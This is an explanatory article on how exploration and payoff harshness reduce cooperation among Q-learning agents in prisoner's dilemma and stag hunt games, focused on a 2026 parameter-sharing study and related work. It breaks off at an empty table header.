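# Why exploration makes cooperation collapse among agents that learn independently

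## What do independent learning, exploration and a collapse of cooperation mean?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and over time shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Examples include pricing programs that compete in the same market and vehicles that pass through the same junction.

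An agent has to take an action to learn what it is worth, so it must sometimes explore by choosing actions other than the one it currently values most. A single agent that explores gives up some reward now to make better choices later. When several agents learn together, one agent's exploration also changes the rewards from which the others learn. If cooperating leaves an agent open to exploitation, this can make cooperation fall from a high level to a low one. Much of the research on that fall uses small games from game theory, in which cooperation is a single action and an experimenter can count how often agents choose it.

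### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, describe a social dilemma as a situation in which each actor gains by behaving selfishly, although all of them would do better if all cooperated. In the two-player form, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward, R. If both defect, each receives the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation, T, and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff, S.

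The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom can shorten their own prison sentence by betraying the other. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
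| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by switching alone. The only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but it is not an equilibrium because a player who switches to defection gets 5 instead of 3.

The stag hunt goes back to Rousseau. In the version in *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes*, hunters earn most by hunting a stag together, but any of them may leave to catch a hare, and the abandoned partner then earns nothing. In the version by Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, cooperating means hunting the stag.

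| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (stag) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Defect (hare) | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A player who defects while the partner cooperates gets 3 instead of 4, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 1 instead of 2. The players' problem is therefore one of trust, because defection is the better action only for a player who expects the partner to defect.

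Fatima and colleagues trace the difference to two motives, greed (T is larger than R) and fear (P is larger than S). The prisoner's dilemma contains both, the stag hunt contains only fear, and the game of chicken contains only greed. They also note that researchers often add a condition to the prisoner's dilemma, 2R > S + T, which ensures that two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

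These are the equilibria of a single round. Learning agents play thousands of rounds, and if they can base each move on earlier ones, the repeated game has many more equilibria, some of them cooperative.

### Two numbers for the strength of a dilemma

Four payoffs are awkward to vary in an experiment, so researchers often reduce them to two differences:

- D_g = T − R is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.
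- D_r = P − S is what a player loses by cooperating against a defector.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) associates D_g with attempts to exploit the partner and D_r with attempts to avoid exploitation. With R = 1 and P = 0, the differences D_g and D_r determine the whole game.

| R = 1, P = 0 | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
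|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −D_r, 1 + D_g |
| Defect | 1 + D_g, −D_r | 0, 0 |

The signs of D_g and D_r determine the class of game. If both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If D_g is negative and D_r is positive, it is a stag hunt, and if D_g is positive and D_r is negative, it is chicken. If both are negative, there is no dilemma. To compare games with other values of R and P, Ito and Tanimoto divide both differences by R − P. After this division, the prisoner's dilemma above has D_g = 1 and D_r = 0.5, and the stag hunt has D_g = −0.5 and D_r = 0.5.

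If the partner cooperates with probability p, defection earns p × D_g + (1 − p) × D_r more than cooperation in that round. In a prisoner's dilemma, this advantage is positive for every p. In a stag hunt, it changes sign at p = D_r / (D_r − D_g). This threshold is one half for the payoffs in the table, so hunting the stag earns more only if the partner does so more than half the time. A larger D_r raises the threshold, which is the basis of risk dominance.

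In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents through one network on games of this form. They set D_g equal to D_r, so one number, payoff harshness, measured how strongly the payoffs punish an exploited cooperator and reward a lone defector. At a harshness of 0.25, a lone defector receives 1.25 and the cooperator it exploits receives −0.25. Both parameters run from 0 to 1 in the paper, and Ito and Tanimoto classify every game with two positive values as a prisoner's dilemma, including those with D_r above D_g, which Weng and Lee describe as resembling the stag hunt.

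When D_g equals D_r, the immediate advantage of defection is D_r whatever the partner does, so p drops out of the formula and random moves by partners don't change the advantage. If more exploration still lowers cooperation in such a game, the cause must be how agents learn or how their current actions affect later rounds.

### How an agent updates its values and explores

Most of the agents in this literature use Q-learning. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is an agent's estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, where the state is whatever the agent observes before it acts. After each action the agent corrects one estimate:

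Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. Each update changes only the value of the action taken.

Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma above observes nothing before it acts, so there is only one state, and that α = 0.1 and γ = 0.5. Let Q(C) = 6, the value of endless mutual cooperation (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on), and Q(D) = 5.5. The agent cooperates, but its partner explores and defects. The reward is 0, the bracket is 0 + 0.5 × 6 − 6 = −3, and Q(C) drops by a tenth of 3, to 5.7. If this happens again, the bracket is 0 + 0.5 × 5.7 − 5.7 = −2.85 and Q(C) drops to 5.415. This is below Q(D), so two exploratory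 defections by the partner have made the agent rank defection above cooperation.

What the agent does next depends on its exploration rule. Under epsilon-greedy exploration it picks a random action with probability epsilon and the highest-valued action otherwise. Under Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax, the probability of an action rises smoothly with its Q-value:

probability of a = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / sum of exp(Q(s, b)/τ) over all actions b

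The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and a high temperature brings it close to a coin toss. With two actions, the probability of cooperating depends only on the difference between the action values, Q(C) − Q(D), divided by the temperature. For the agent in the example, the rules give these probabilities of cooperating.

| | Gap | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 0.1 | Boltzmann, τ = 1 |
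|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 95% | 99% | 62% |
| After one exploitation | 0.2 | 95% | 88% | 55% |
| After two | −0.085 | 5% | 30% | 48% |

An epsilon-greedy agent changes its behaviour only when the ranking of its two action values flips. A Boltzmann agent's behaviour shifts gradually as the values change, and becomes more random when they are close, even at a constant temperature. The effect of a given temperature also depends on the size of the payoffs. A temperature of 0.1 adds little randomness in a game with payoffs up to 5, but much more in one where the actions' payoffs differ by a few hundredths.

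Experimenters either hold exploration constant, as Goll and colleagues do, or reduce it on a schedule during training, as Weng and Lee do.

### Why the guarantee for a single learner fails

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single agent's Q-learning estimates converge to an optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) if the environment is a finite Markov decision process and the agent keeps trying every action. In such a process, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and the probabilities that link them never change.

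A learning partner violates the condition that probabilities stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation earns 3p on average against a partner who cooperates with probability p, and defection earns 1 + 4p. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the average reward for cooperating falls from 2.7 to 1.5, though the rules of the game stay the same. The quantity the agent is estimating therefore changes while it learns, partly because of its own behaviour. This change over time in the rewards and transitions that an agent faces is called non-stationarity.

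Learning can still succeed without the proof. Goll and colleagues point out that practitioners often use independent learners anyway because they adapt and scale easily, and that these learners can earn rewards comparable with those of more sophisticated methods. Even with the proof, a learner would converge to defection against a partner with a fixed p and no memory, because defection earns 1 + p more than cooperation in every round. If two agents without memory cooperate for a while, it is because both are learning at once.

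Partners can disturb an agent's rewards by changing their policies as they learn, or by occasionally taking a random action while their policies stay the same. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, treat these as separate problems and call the second "alter-exploration". Their survey covers games in which all agents receive the same reward, but the distinction applies equally to social dilemmas.

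If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores in a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For an agent with four neighbours and ε = 0.1, at least one neighbour explores in 34% of steps. With two actions, half of the random picks match the action the neighbour would have chosen anyway, so at least one neighbour actually deviates in about 19% of steps. This probability rises quickly with the number of neighbours, even when each explores rarely.

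Random actions at a constant rate make an environment noisy but do not change it over time. The average reward for each action stays the same, so an agent could learn it by averaging over enough rounds. Exploration makes the environment non-stationary when the exploration rate falls on a schedule, or when other agents respond to the noise as if it were a change of policy. Matignon and colleagues describe that response as a vicious circle, in which agents that adapt too quickly to a partner's random action alter their own policies and so destabilise others.

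The exploited agent in the worked example cannot tell from a single reward of 0 whether its partner has switched to defection or was only exploring. A high learning rate helps the agent adapt quickly to a real switch but makes it overreact to an exploratory defection. Lowering the rate reduces the overreaction but slows the adaptation.

### Independent learners and shared networks

An independent learner updates only from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Claus and Boutilier distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners in 1998. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that joint-action learners observe what the other agents do and include the joint action in the Q-learning update. Independent learners need far less memory. In an example from Matignon and colleagues with seven agents and six actions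 each, independent learners store 42 values per state, while joint-action learners need 6^7, or 279,936.

Large populations often use parameter sharing, in which many agents train one common network. The network replaces the table of Q-values, taking a state as input and outputting a value for each action. The agents look independent because each acts on its own observations, but they do not learn independently. The possible arrangements for 900 agents, the number in Weng and Lee's main experiment, include the following:

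| Arrangement | Separate sets of Q-values | Experience that trains an agent's Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent learners | 900 | Its own |
| Ten groups, one network per group | 10 | That of the 90 agents in its group |
| One network for all | 1 | That of all 900 agents |

Suppose one agent explores by defecting and exploits a neighbour. If the two learn fully independently, the neighbour's value for cooperation falls and the explorer's value for defection rises, in two separate sets of estimates. If they train through one network, both experiences update the same estimates, which every other agent also uses to act. But a single encounter has little weight among the experiences of 900 agents, so one unlucky pairing affects a shared network less. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger. Weng and Lee compared one common network with ten groups and did not run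 900 separate learners, so applying their results to independent learners would require further evidence.

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent Q-learners with cooperating ones in a simulated hunt on a grid. Tan uses "cooperating" to mean exchanging information, not choosing C over D. Two hunters that shared one policy, an early form of parameter sharing, learned faster than two independent hunters but ended at the same level of performance. When catching the prey took two hunters at once, independent hunters did worse, which Tan attributed to their inability to distinguish a nearby partner from a distant one. Hunters that could see their partners started more slowly, because they had more states to learn about, but later overtook the independent ones.

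Later work has not shown that this holds in general. *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a predator–prey world that limited the agents' speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage, and fully independent learning frequently did better.

### Two meanings of collapse

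Researchers use "collapse of cooperation" in two senses. One is a drop in cooperation from one parameter setting to another. Researchers train agents with different values of exploration or another parameter and compare how much they cooperate. Cooperation can collapse in this sense even if no agent ever cooperated and then stopped. Weng and Lee trained each population for 95,000 steps, switched learning off, and recorded the share of cooperative actions over another 5,000 steps. They averaged this share over 30 runs with different random seeds. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) uses a similar design but measures the percentage of runs that reach cooperation. It reports that smaller values of epsilon and of the learning rate make cooperation more likely.

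In the other sense of collapse, cooperation falls over time within one run. In the simulations of *Learned Collusion* (2023), two Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma reach joint cooperation and then lose it. Their play becomes disorganised, their Q-values fall, and a long phase of defection follows. Goll and colleagues describe cooperation between their learners as a metastable phase, a long stretch of steady behaviour that looks permanent but eventually ends.

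Both kinds of fall can occur in one system. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) reports that Q-learners in a family of prisoner's dilemmas cooperate only when joint cooperation is attractive enough, and even then only in cycles. Barfuss and colleagues modelled two learners whose defection can degrade their shared environment. From every starting point, the learners ended in full defection when the discount factor was below 0.7 and in full cooperation when it was above 0.85. Between those values, both outcomes were possible. Two learning paths that started there from almost the same point appeared to have settled after about 180 steps, stayed where they were for more than 200 more, and then moved to very different strategies.

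The length of a run therefore affects what an experiment can detect. A run that stops during a metastable phase is counted as cooperative. If stronger exploration shortens these phases, cooperation measured at a fixed time will be lower in settings with more exploration because it will already have collapsed in more of the runs. The average that Weng and Lee took after training cannot distinguish a population that never cooperated from one that cooperated for most of training and then stopped.

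## What happens to cooperation when exploration and payoff harshness rise together?

Weng and Lee trained separate populations at many combinations of exploration and payoff harshness, then compared how much the populations cooperated. Cooperation fell as either factor rose and was lowest where both were high. This result is about parameter sharing, because all 900 agents in the main experiment trained one network.

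### The lattice and the shared network

The agents occupied a 30-by-30 grid, and each played against its four nearest neighbours. An agent chose one action per step and played it against all four, so retaliating against one defector also hurt the other three.

Before acting, each agent observed its own last action and the last action of each of its four neighbours. Each action was binary, so there were 2^5 = 32 possible states. Agents could not observe how much the others were exploring or how far training had progressed.

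The shared network was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, with one hidden layer of 96 units. The agents stored their experiences in a common replay buffer that held 90,000 entries, and the network trained on random samples of 256. If each agent adds one experience per step, the buffer covers only the last 100 steps, so the network always trains on recent behaviour. The discount factor was 0.99.

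Instead of the basic Q-learning update, Weng and Lee used five-step returns, which add up the rewards of five consecutive steps and use the network's estimate for the rest. An agent may pick some of the later actions at random, and their rewards still count towards the value of the first action. An agent's own exploration can therefore distort its estimates directly, in addition to the effect of its neighbours' exploration.

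Payoff harshness ranged from 0.10 to 0.40. When D_g equals D_r, cooperating amounts to giving up D_r so that the partner gains 1 + D_r. The partner's gain was therefore 11 times the cooperator's loss at a harshness of 0.10 and 3.5 times at 0.40. Even 0.40 is mild compared with the textbook prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where D_g is 1 and D_r is 0.5.

### What the exploration index measures

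The agents used Boltzmann exploration. The whole population shared one temperature, which fell linearly during training. Weng and Lee summarise each schedule by an index, B, which is the mean temperature over the first half of the decline.

The formula for B follows from the straight line. Halfway through, the temperature is (initial + final) / 2. The mean of a straight line over an interval is the average of its two ends, so

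B ≈ [initial + (initial + final) / 2] / 2 = (3 × initial + final) / 4.

B therefore depends mostly on the initial temperature. The temperature declined over all 95,000 training steps, so a population that started at a higher temperature also spent less time learning at low temperatures. The following schedules, chosen for illustration, show how the amount and timing of exploration vary together.

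| Temperature during training | B | Mean over all of training | Training steps below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 23,750 |
| Constant at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Falls from 1.0 to 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.55 | about 10,600 |

The first two schedules have the same B, but only one gives agents any time to learn from partners who act fairly predictably. The first and third differ in both B and the length of this period. Learning stopped as soon as the temperature reached its final value, so a population with a high B may have cooperated less because early exploration did lasting damage, or because the agents had too little time to recover. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding the same long period of low-temperature training to every schedule.

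### How far cooperation fell

Weng and Lee present the main result as a heat map of the mean share of cooperative actions over 30 runs, with B on one axis and D_r on the other. As payoffs became harsher, cooperation stayed high if exploration was weak but fell quickly if it was strong. The means changed gradually across the map, but this does not establish that individual runs did.

Weng and Lee summarised the map by calculating a threshold, D_r*(B), for each level of exploration. It is the largest harshness in the tested range at which mean cooperation stays above 0.55. The threshold fell steadily as B rose, so populations that explored more needed milder payoffs to keep cooperating.

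Weng and Lee chose the cut-off of 0.55 so that the crossing would fall within the tested range, and the value has no special meaning in the theory. They used 0.15 for populations split into ten networks, which cooperated much less. Cooperation changes smoothly around the thresholds, and a different cut-off would give different thresholds, though Weng and Lee compare them to phase transitions in coupled dynamical systems, in which several changing processes influence one another.

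A cut-off of 0.55 is also close to the 50% cooperation that agents would reach by tossing coins. A population can fall below it because its agents are nearly indifferent between the two actions, even if they don't yet prefer defection. Weng and Lee did find that the gap between the two action values shrank as B rose.

Some randomness also remained when Weng and Lee measured cooperation, because the agents still chose by the Boltzmann rule at a temperature of 0.10. They therefore ran a further check at D_r = 0.25 with agents they describe as greedy, meaning that the agents always take the action they value most. Cooperation again fell as B rose. However, Weng and Lee write that they made the agents greedy by setting the evaluation temperature to 1. Under the Boltzmann rule, a temperature of 1 makes choices more random than a temperature of 0.10, and greedy choice requires a temperature close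 to zero. Either the description contains a mistake or the check did not remove exploration.

Very low cooperation is still informative without this check. With two actions, the Boltzmann rule picks the higher-valued one at least half the time, whatever the temperature. If agents cooperate in 20% of their decisions, they can have valued cooperation more highly in at most 40% of them, so they had learned to value defection more in most of them. Random choice during evaluation could pull a high cooperation rate down towards 50%, but not as low as 20%.

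### Changes to the population and the learning algorithm

Weng and Lee repeated the experiment with larger populations and with five changes to the learning algorithm, all at D_r = 0.25. Cooperation declined with B in every case.

| What they changed | Effect when exploration was weak |
|---|---|
| Population (900, 1,600 or 2,500 agents) | Larger populations cooperated slightly less |
| Size of the hidden layer | Larger networks cooperated more |
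| Size of the replay buffer | Larger buffers led to more cooperation |
| Discount factor | The level of cooperation shifted |
| Loss function, which measures the network's errors | Smooth L1 loss led to more cooperation than squared error |
| Optimizer, which adjusts the network's weights | AdamW led to more cooperation than Adam; RMSprop gave low cooperation at every B |

These choices mainly affected the starting level of cooperation. Larger networks, for example, started higher but ended about as low as small ones when exploration was strong. The decline is therefore unlikely to come from too small a network or one unlucky choice of optimizer.

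The checks cover less than Weng and Lee suggest. They write in their discussion that the collapse also persists across learning rates, but the learning rate is not among the five settings they compare. The number of steps in the return, through which an agent's own random actions enter its estimates, is also not among them. Every check used the same harshness, so none tests whether the interaction between exploration and payoffs holds under a different algorithm.

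### Changes to who plays whom

The grid itself could have protected cooperation, because each agent keeps meeting the same four neighbours. Weng and Lee compared it with three other networks of the same size, again at D_r = 0.25. Each agent had exactly four neighbours in the modular network, where agents formed clusters, and in the random network, where chance determined the links. In the small-world network, which combines local links with some long-range ones, agents had four neighbours on average.

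Cooperation followed almost the same curve on the grid, the modular network and the random network, staying relatively high up to a B of about 0.2 and then declining. On the small-world network, it was low at every level of exploration. In the overview of their results, Weng and Lee write that random topologies eliminate cooperation, but their detailed results show this only for the small-world network, not for the random network.

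They attribute the small-world failure to long-range links, which mix the population quickly. The random network makes this explanation doubtful, because most of its links are long-range too. With 900 agents and four neighbours each, two agents in a random network are about six links apart on average, compared with 15 on a grid whose edges wrap around.

Variation in the number of neighbours is another possible explanation. The usual method of building a small-world network moves the ends of links at random, which leaves some agents with more than four neighbours and others with fewer, but the five-digit state has room for exactly four. Weng and Lee held only the average number of neighbours constant, so their comparison cannot rule this out.

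The structure of the interaction network also affects agents that do not share a neural network. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, gave each of 32 agents its own deep Q-network and a constant epsilon of 0.05. Their payoffs correspond to D_g = D_r = 0.25, the same harshness as in Weng and Lee's comparison. In each round, an agent met a randomly chosen neighbour and saw only that neighbour's previous action.

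On small-world networks with an average of four neighbours per agent, Son and colleagues found that fewer than 60% of interactions ended in mutual defection when agents were on average more than 3.5 links apart, but more than 90% did when the average distance was below 3. They suggest that defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour and reaches everyone sooner when paths are short.

This explanation fits agents that learn separately better than agents that share a network, because a change in the shared network's values reaches every agent at once, however far apart they are. That could be why Weng and Lee got such similar results on the grid and the random network, but it does not explain their small-world result. The distances are also not directly comparable between the two studies. If each of 900 agents has four neighbours, the average distance is at least about 5.2 links, well above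 the range in which Son and colleagues saw the change.

Having more neighbours also made cooperation harder. In a second type of network, Son and colleagues linked each pair of agents with a fixed probability. Most runs ended in complete mutual defection once that probability exceeded 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same strategy several times in a row, so it has less to gain from cooperating with a partner that reciprocates. Neither study shows how exploration interacts with a denser network, because Weng and Lee kept the average at four neighbours and Son and colleagues never varied exploration.

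### Temptation and exploitation as separate incentives

Weng and Lee call a rise in D_r an increase in "incentive asymmetry". This refers to the gap between the payoffs of a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits. The gap is 1 + 2D_r, which grows from 1.2 to 1.8 over the tested range. The game remains symmetric because both players face the same payoff table.

Weng and Lee always raised D_g and D_r together, so their results cannot show whether cooperation suffers more from the temptation to exploit a partner or from the risk of being exploited. The distinction matters because exploration affects the two incentives differently. The table below gives the immediate gain from defecting in three games, against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time and against one who chooses at random.

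| D_g | D_r | Partner cooperates 90% of the time | Partner cooperates 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

If a mostly cooperative partner becomes more random, the gain from defecting stays the same in the first game, shrinks in the second and almost doubles in the third. Weng and Lee tested only games of the first kind. In games where D_r is larger than D_g, exploration by partners would also strengthen the immediate incentive to defect, so cooperation might fall sooner. Where D_g is larger, exploration would weaken that incentive, which would counteract the fall in cooperation.

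Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, model two independent learners that each remember one round. Their model has separate parameters for the payoffs T, R, P and S, the discount factor, the learning rate and a constant epsilon. They derive a boundary between settings where the pair spends more time in cooperative strategies and settings where defection dominates.

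The boundary depends on the gap in value between the better and the worse action under each pair of strategies. When the gap is large, random fluctuations are less likely to reverse the ranking, so the strategies last longer. In simulations, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary predicted which side would dominate with macro F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, between 0.85 and 0.95 out of 1. Payoffs and exploration therefore jointly determine the outcome for two fully independent learners as well. But their system is much smaller, and cooperation can dominate in it even though exploration never stops.

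### Asymmetry between agents

A dilemma can also be asymmetric in its payoffs. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, call a social dilemma asymmetric if two agents differ in at least one of R, T, S and P. Their examples include a game from Sheposh and Gallo (1973) and one from Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2007). Dividing each player's D_g and D_r by that player's own R − P reveals two kinds of inequality.

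| Game and player | R | T | S | P | D_g | D_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheposh and Gallo, row player | 4 | 5 | −3 | −2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Sheposh and Gallo, column player | 12 | 15 | −9 | −6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Charness and colleagues, row player | 10 | 13 | 2 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Charness and colleagues, column player | 13 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

In Sheposh and Gallo's game, the column player's payoffs are three times as large as the row player's, but the dilemma is equally strong for both. The difference in scale would still matter under Boltzmann exploration, because the player with larger payoffs would tend to choose less randomly at the same temperature. In the game from Charness and colleagues, the row player has a much stronger incentive to defect than the column player, even after adjusting for scale.

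Demir and colleagues trained independent deep Q-learners in games where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour instead of a single action. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. In one asymmetric version, one agent earned 1.5 per coin and lost 3 when its partner took one of its coins, while the other earned 0.5 and lost 1. Both learned to collect every coin they could, and their average return fell to about zero.

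Asymmetry alone does not explain that failure, because agents that collect coins indiscriminately also earn about zero on average in the symmetric version, where a coin is worth 1 and the penalty is 2. The experiment also does not show whether exploration made the failure worse, because Demir and colleagues report only one exploration schedule in the extended version of *Fairness over Equality*, with epsilon falling from 0.8 to 0.1 over the first million steps.

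Demir and colleagues studied inequality in Harvest, a game where ten agents collect apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby, and can "zap" one another out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned three times as much per apple as the other five. The researchers tried a common remedy for social dilemmas, which adjusts an agent's reward when its earnings differ from those of others. In one version, the low earners targeted the high earners with zaps, because this narrowed the difference in rewards. The targeting disappeared when they instead compared each agent's earnings with its own possible range and gave the high earners a stronger incentive to be fair.

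## Is sharing one network between agents the cause?

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to parameter sharing. They argue that one network cannot keep stable values for cooperation while it learns from hundreds of exploring agents. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. Splitting the population among ten networks changed how cooperation responded to exploration, but the agents also cooperated much less to begin with. Other researchers have found low cooperation even when every agent learns separately, so it does not require sharing.

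### How exploration could spread through a shared network

Suppose every agent on the grid cooperates at D_r = 0.25, and one of them explores by defecting. Its reward, which is the average over its four games, rises from 1 to 1.25. Each of its four neighbours gets 1.25 less in one game, so each neighbour's reward falls from 1 to 0.69. On the next step, the neighbours also observe a defection, which may change what they do.

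All these experiences enter the common replay buffer. The network has to give each action one value in each state, even though the same state can arise in different circumstances. In Weng and Lee's example, an agent sees four cooperating neighbours. At one stage of training this may reflect lasting cooperation, and at another it may be a coincidence in a population that mostly defects. The network has no input that distinguishes the two cases. According to Weng and Lee, stronger exploration creates more of these conflicts, until the network no longer separates the values of cooperation and defection.

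Part of this chain does not depend on sharing a network, because an exploring agent disturbs its neighbours' rewards just as much when each neighbour has its own. The disturbance does not favour defection by itself, because when D_g equals D_r, the immediate advantage of defecting is the same whatever the partner does.

The conflict between experiences does depend on sharing, but Weng and Lee's design allowed little of it. Agents that use the same network and the same temperature are always at the same stage of learning, although Weng and Lee write that the network receives conflicting signals from agents at different stages. These agents also have the same payoffs and number of neighbours, so on average one set of values is right for all of them. The buffer does not mix early and late experiences either, because it covers only 100 steps, and a temperature that falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during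 training changes by less than 0.001 in that time.

Older conditions can still influence the network because a deep Q-network usually estimates the value of later states with an older copy of itself. Weng and Lee refreshed this copy only every 2,000 steps. In a five-step return with a discount factor of 0.99, the copy's estimate has a weight of 0.95. Values learned under heavy exploration can therefore persist after the temperature has dropped, but 900 separate networks with the same settings would have the same lag.

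Pooling experience can also harm learning when the learners behave differently. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* reports that agents that share their data can perform significantly worse than an agent trained alone, partly because each agent generated little of the data it learned from. Weng and Lee's main experiment does not have this problem, because one network chose all the actions in its buffer.

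### Whether the network was too small

The network is unlikely to be short of capacity in this experiment, although Weng and Lee write that it must fit incompatible signals within a fixed capacity. It has to store only 64 values, one for each combination of 32 states and two actions. A network with five inputs, 96 hidden units and two outputs has 770 parameters. Even 32 hidden units of the type Weng and Lee used can reproduce any set of values for 32 states. Weng and Lee's check with larger networks is also evidence against a capacity shortage.

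Shared networks can also represent cooperation in games far more complex than a choice between two actions. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents in nine environments, including versions of Coins and Harvest, where each agent sees an 11-by-11 area of a grid. Their main training curves come from agents that share one policy network. These agents typically earned more when every agent received the group's total reward than when each received only its own. A common reward removes the conflict of interest, so this result does not show that sharing a network is harmless in a social dilemma.

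A network with enough capacity can still have trouble with precision. When D_g equals D_r, the payoffs in a game add up to 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The average reward per agent therefore equals the share of cooperative actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, the long-run value of a steady reward is 100 times that reward, so at 50% cooperation the correct values are around 50. At a temperature of 0.10, a difference of 0.1 between the values of the two actions is enough to change behaviour substantially. The network therefore has to estimate values near 50 with an error well below 0.2%.

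This could explain why the loss function and the optimizer affected cooperation so much in Weng and Lee's checks. It would be a problem for any deep Q-network with these settings, shared or separate. Different states also use the same hidden units in a neural network, so an update for one state can disturb the values of others. An experimenter could remove both problems by replacing the network with a single shared table of 64 values. If cooperation still collapsed, the way a neural network represents states could not be the cause.

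### Ten networks instead of one

Weng and Lee tested the role of sharing by randomly dividing the 900 agents on the grid into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. With one network for all agents, the highest payoff harshness at which cooperation survived fell steadily as exploration increased. With ten networks, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered when exploration was strong. Weng and Lee conclude that sharing each network among fewer agents makes cooperation more robust.

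The comparison depends on the cut-off for survival, which Weng and Lee set at 15% for the grouped agents and 55% for the fully shared network because the grouped agents cooperated so much less. They argue that this difference does not matter because they compare trends, not levels. But the levels are also evidence about sharing. If sharing were the main obstacle to cooperation, ten networks should have cooperated more than one, at least when exploration was strong enough to cause a collapse. A population that already cooperates little also has less room to decline.

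The two cut-offs also mark different events. If the gap between the action values is the same in every decision, then at the evaluation temperature of 0.10, agents cooperate 55% of the time when they value cooperation 0.02 more than defection, and 15% of the time when they value defection 0.17 more. The shared network's cut-off therefore marks where a slight preference for cooperation disappears, while the groups' cut-off marks where the preference for defection becomes strong.

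The partial recovery therefore may not mean that any agents learned to prefer cooperation. If strong exploration shrinks the gap between the values, as it did in the shared network, agents that used to prefer defection become closer to indifferent. Their cooperation then rises towards 50% and can pass the 15% mark again. Weng and Lee report the gap only for the shared network, so their results cannot rule this out.

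Splitting the network also changed several other conditions. The figures below assume one training update per step, as in Weng and Lee's description of the algorithm, and a buffer of 90,000 experiences for each network.

| | One network | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per network | 900 | 90 |
| Neighbours with the same network, on average | 4 of 4 | 0.4 of 4 |
| Steps of experience in the buffer | 100 | 1,000 |
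| Average number of times training uses each experience | 0.28 | 2.8 |

The second row may explain why the groups cooperated less. With one network, an agent and its neighbours all follow the same policy. If the network starts to favour cooperation in some state, every agent in that state becomes more cooperative, and cooperators are more likely to meet one another. With ten networks, a change in one reaches only about a tenth of an agent's neighbours, so a group that becomes more cooperative mostly benefits the other nine. If so, sharing a network supports cooperation when exploration is weak, and cooperation with the shared network declines steeply partly because that advantage is lost.

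The last two rows matter because each group would train on older experience and reuse it ten times as often, and either change could affect cooperation even if the number of agents per network stayed the same. To isolate the effect of sharing, an experimenter would have to vary the number of networks from one to 900, keep the age and reuse of the data constant, and report the level of cooperation itself.

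According to an abstract of the paper that third-party websites quote, the collapse disappears without parameter sharing. The January 2026 text contains no experiment that could show this, because its ten groups of 90 agents still share networks within each group.

### Telling the network about exploration and training

Weng and Lee also tested whether the network fails because it lacks information about the stage of training. They kept one network for all agents and extended the five-digit state with the current temperature, with a coarse measure of training progress, or with both. This resembles replay fingerprints, which label stored experiences with the stage of training at which agents collected them.

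| Added to the state | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|
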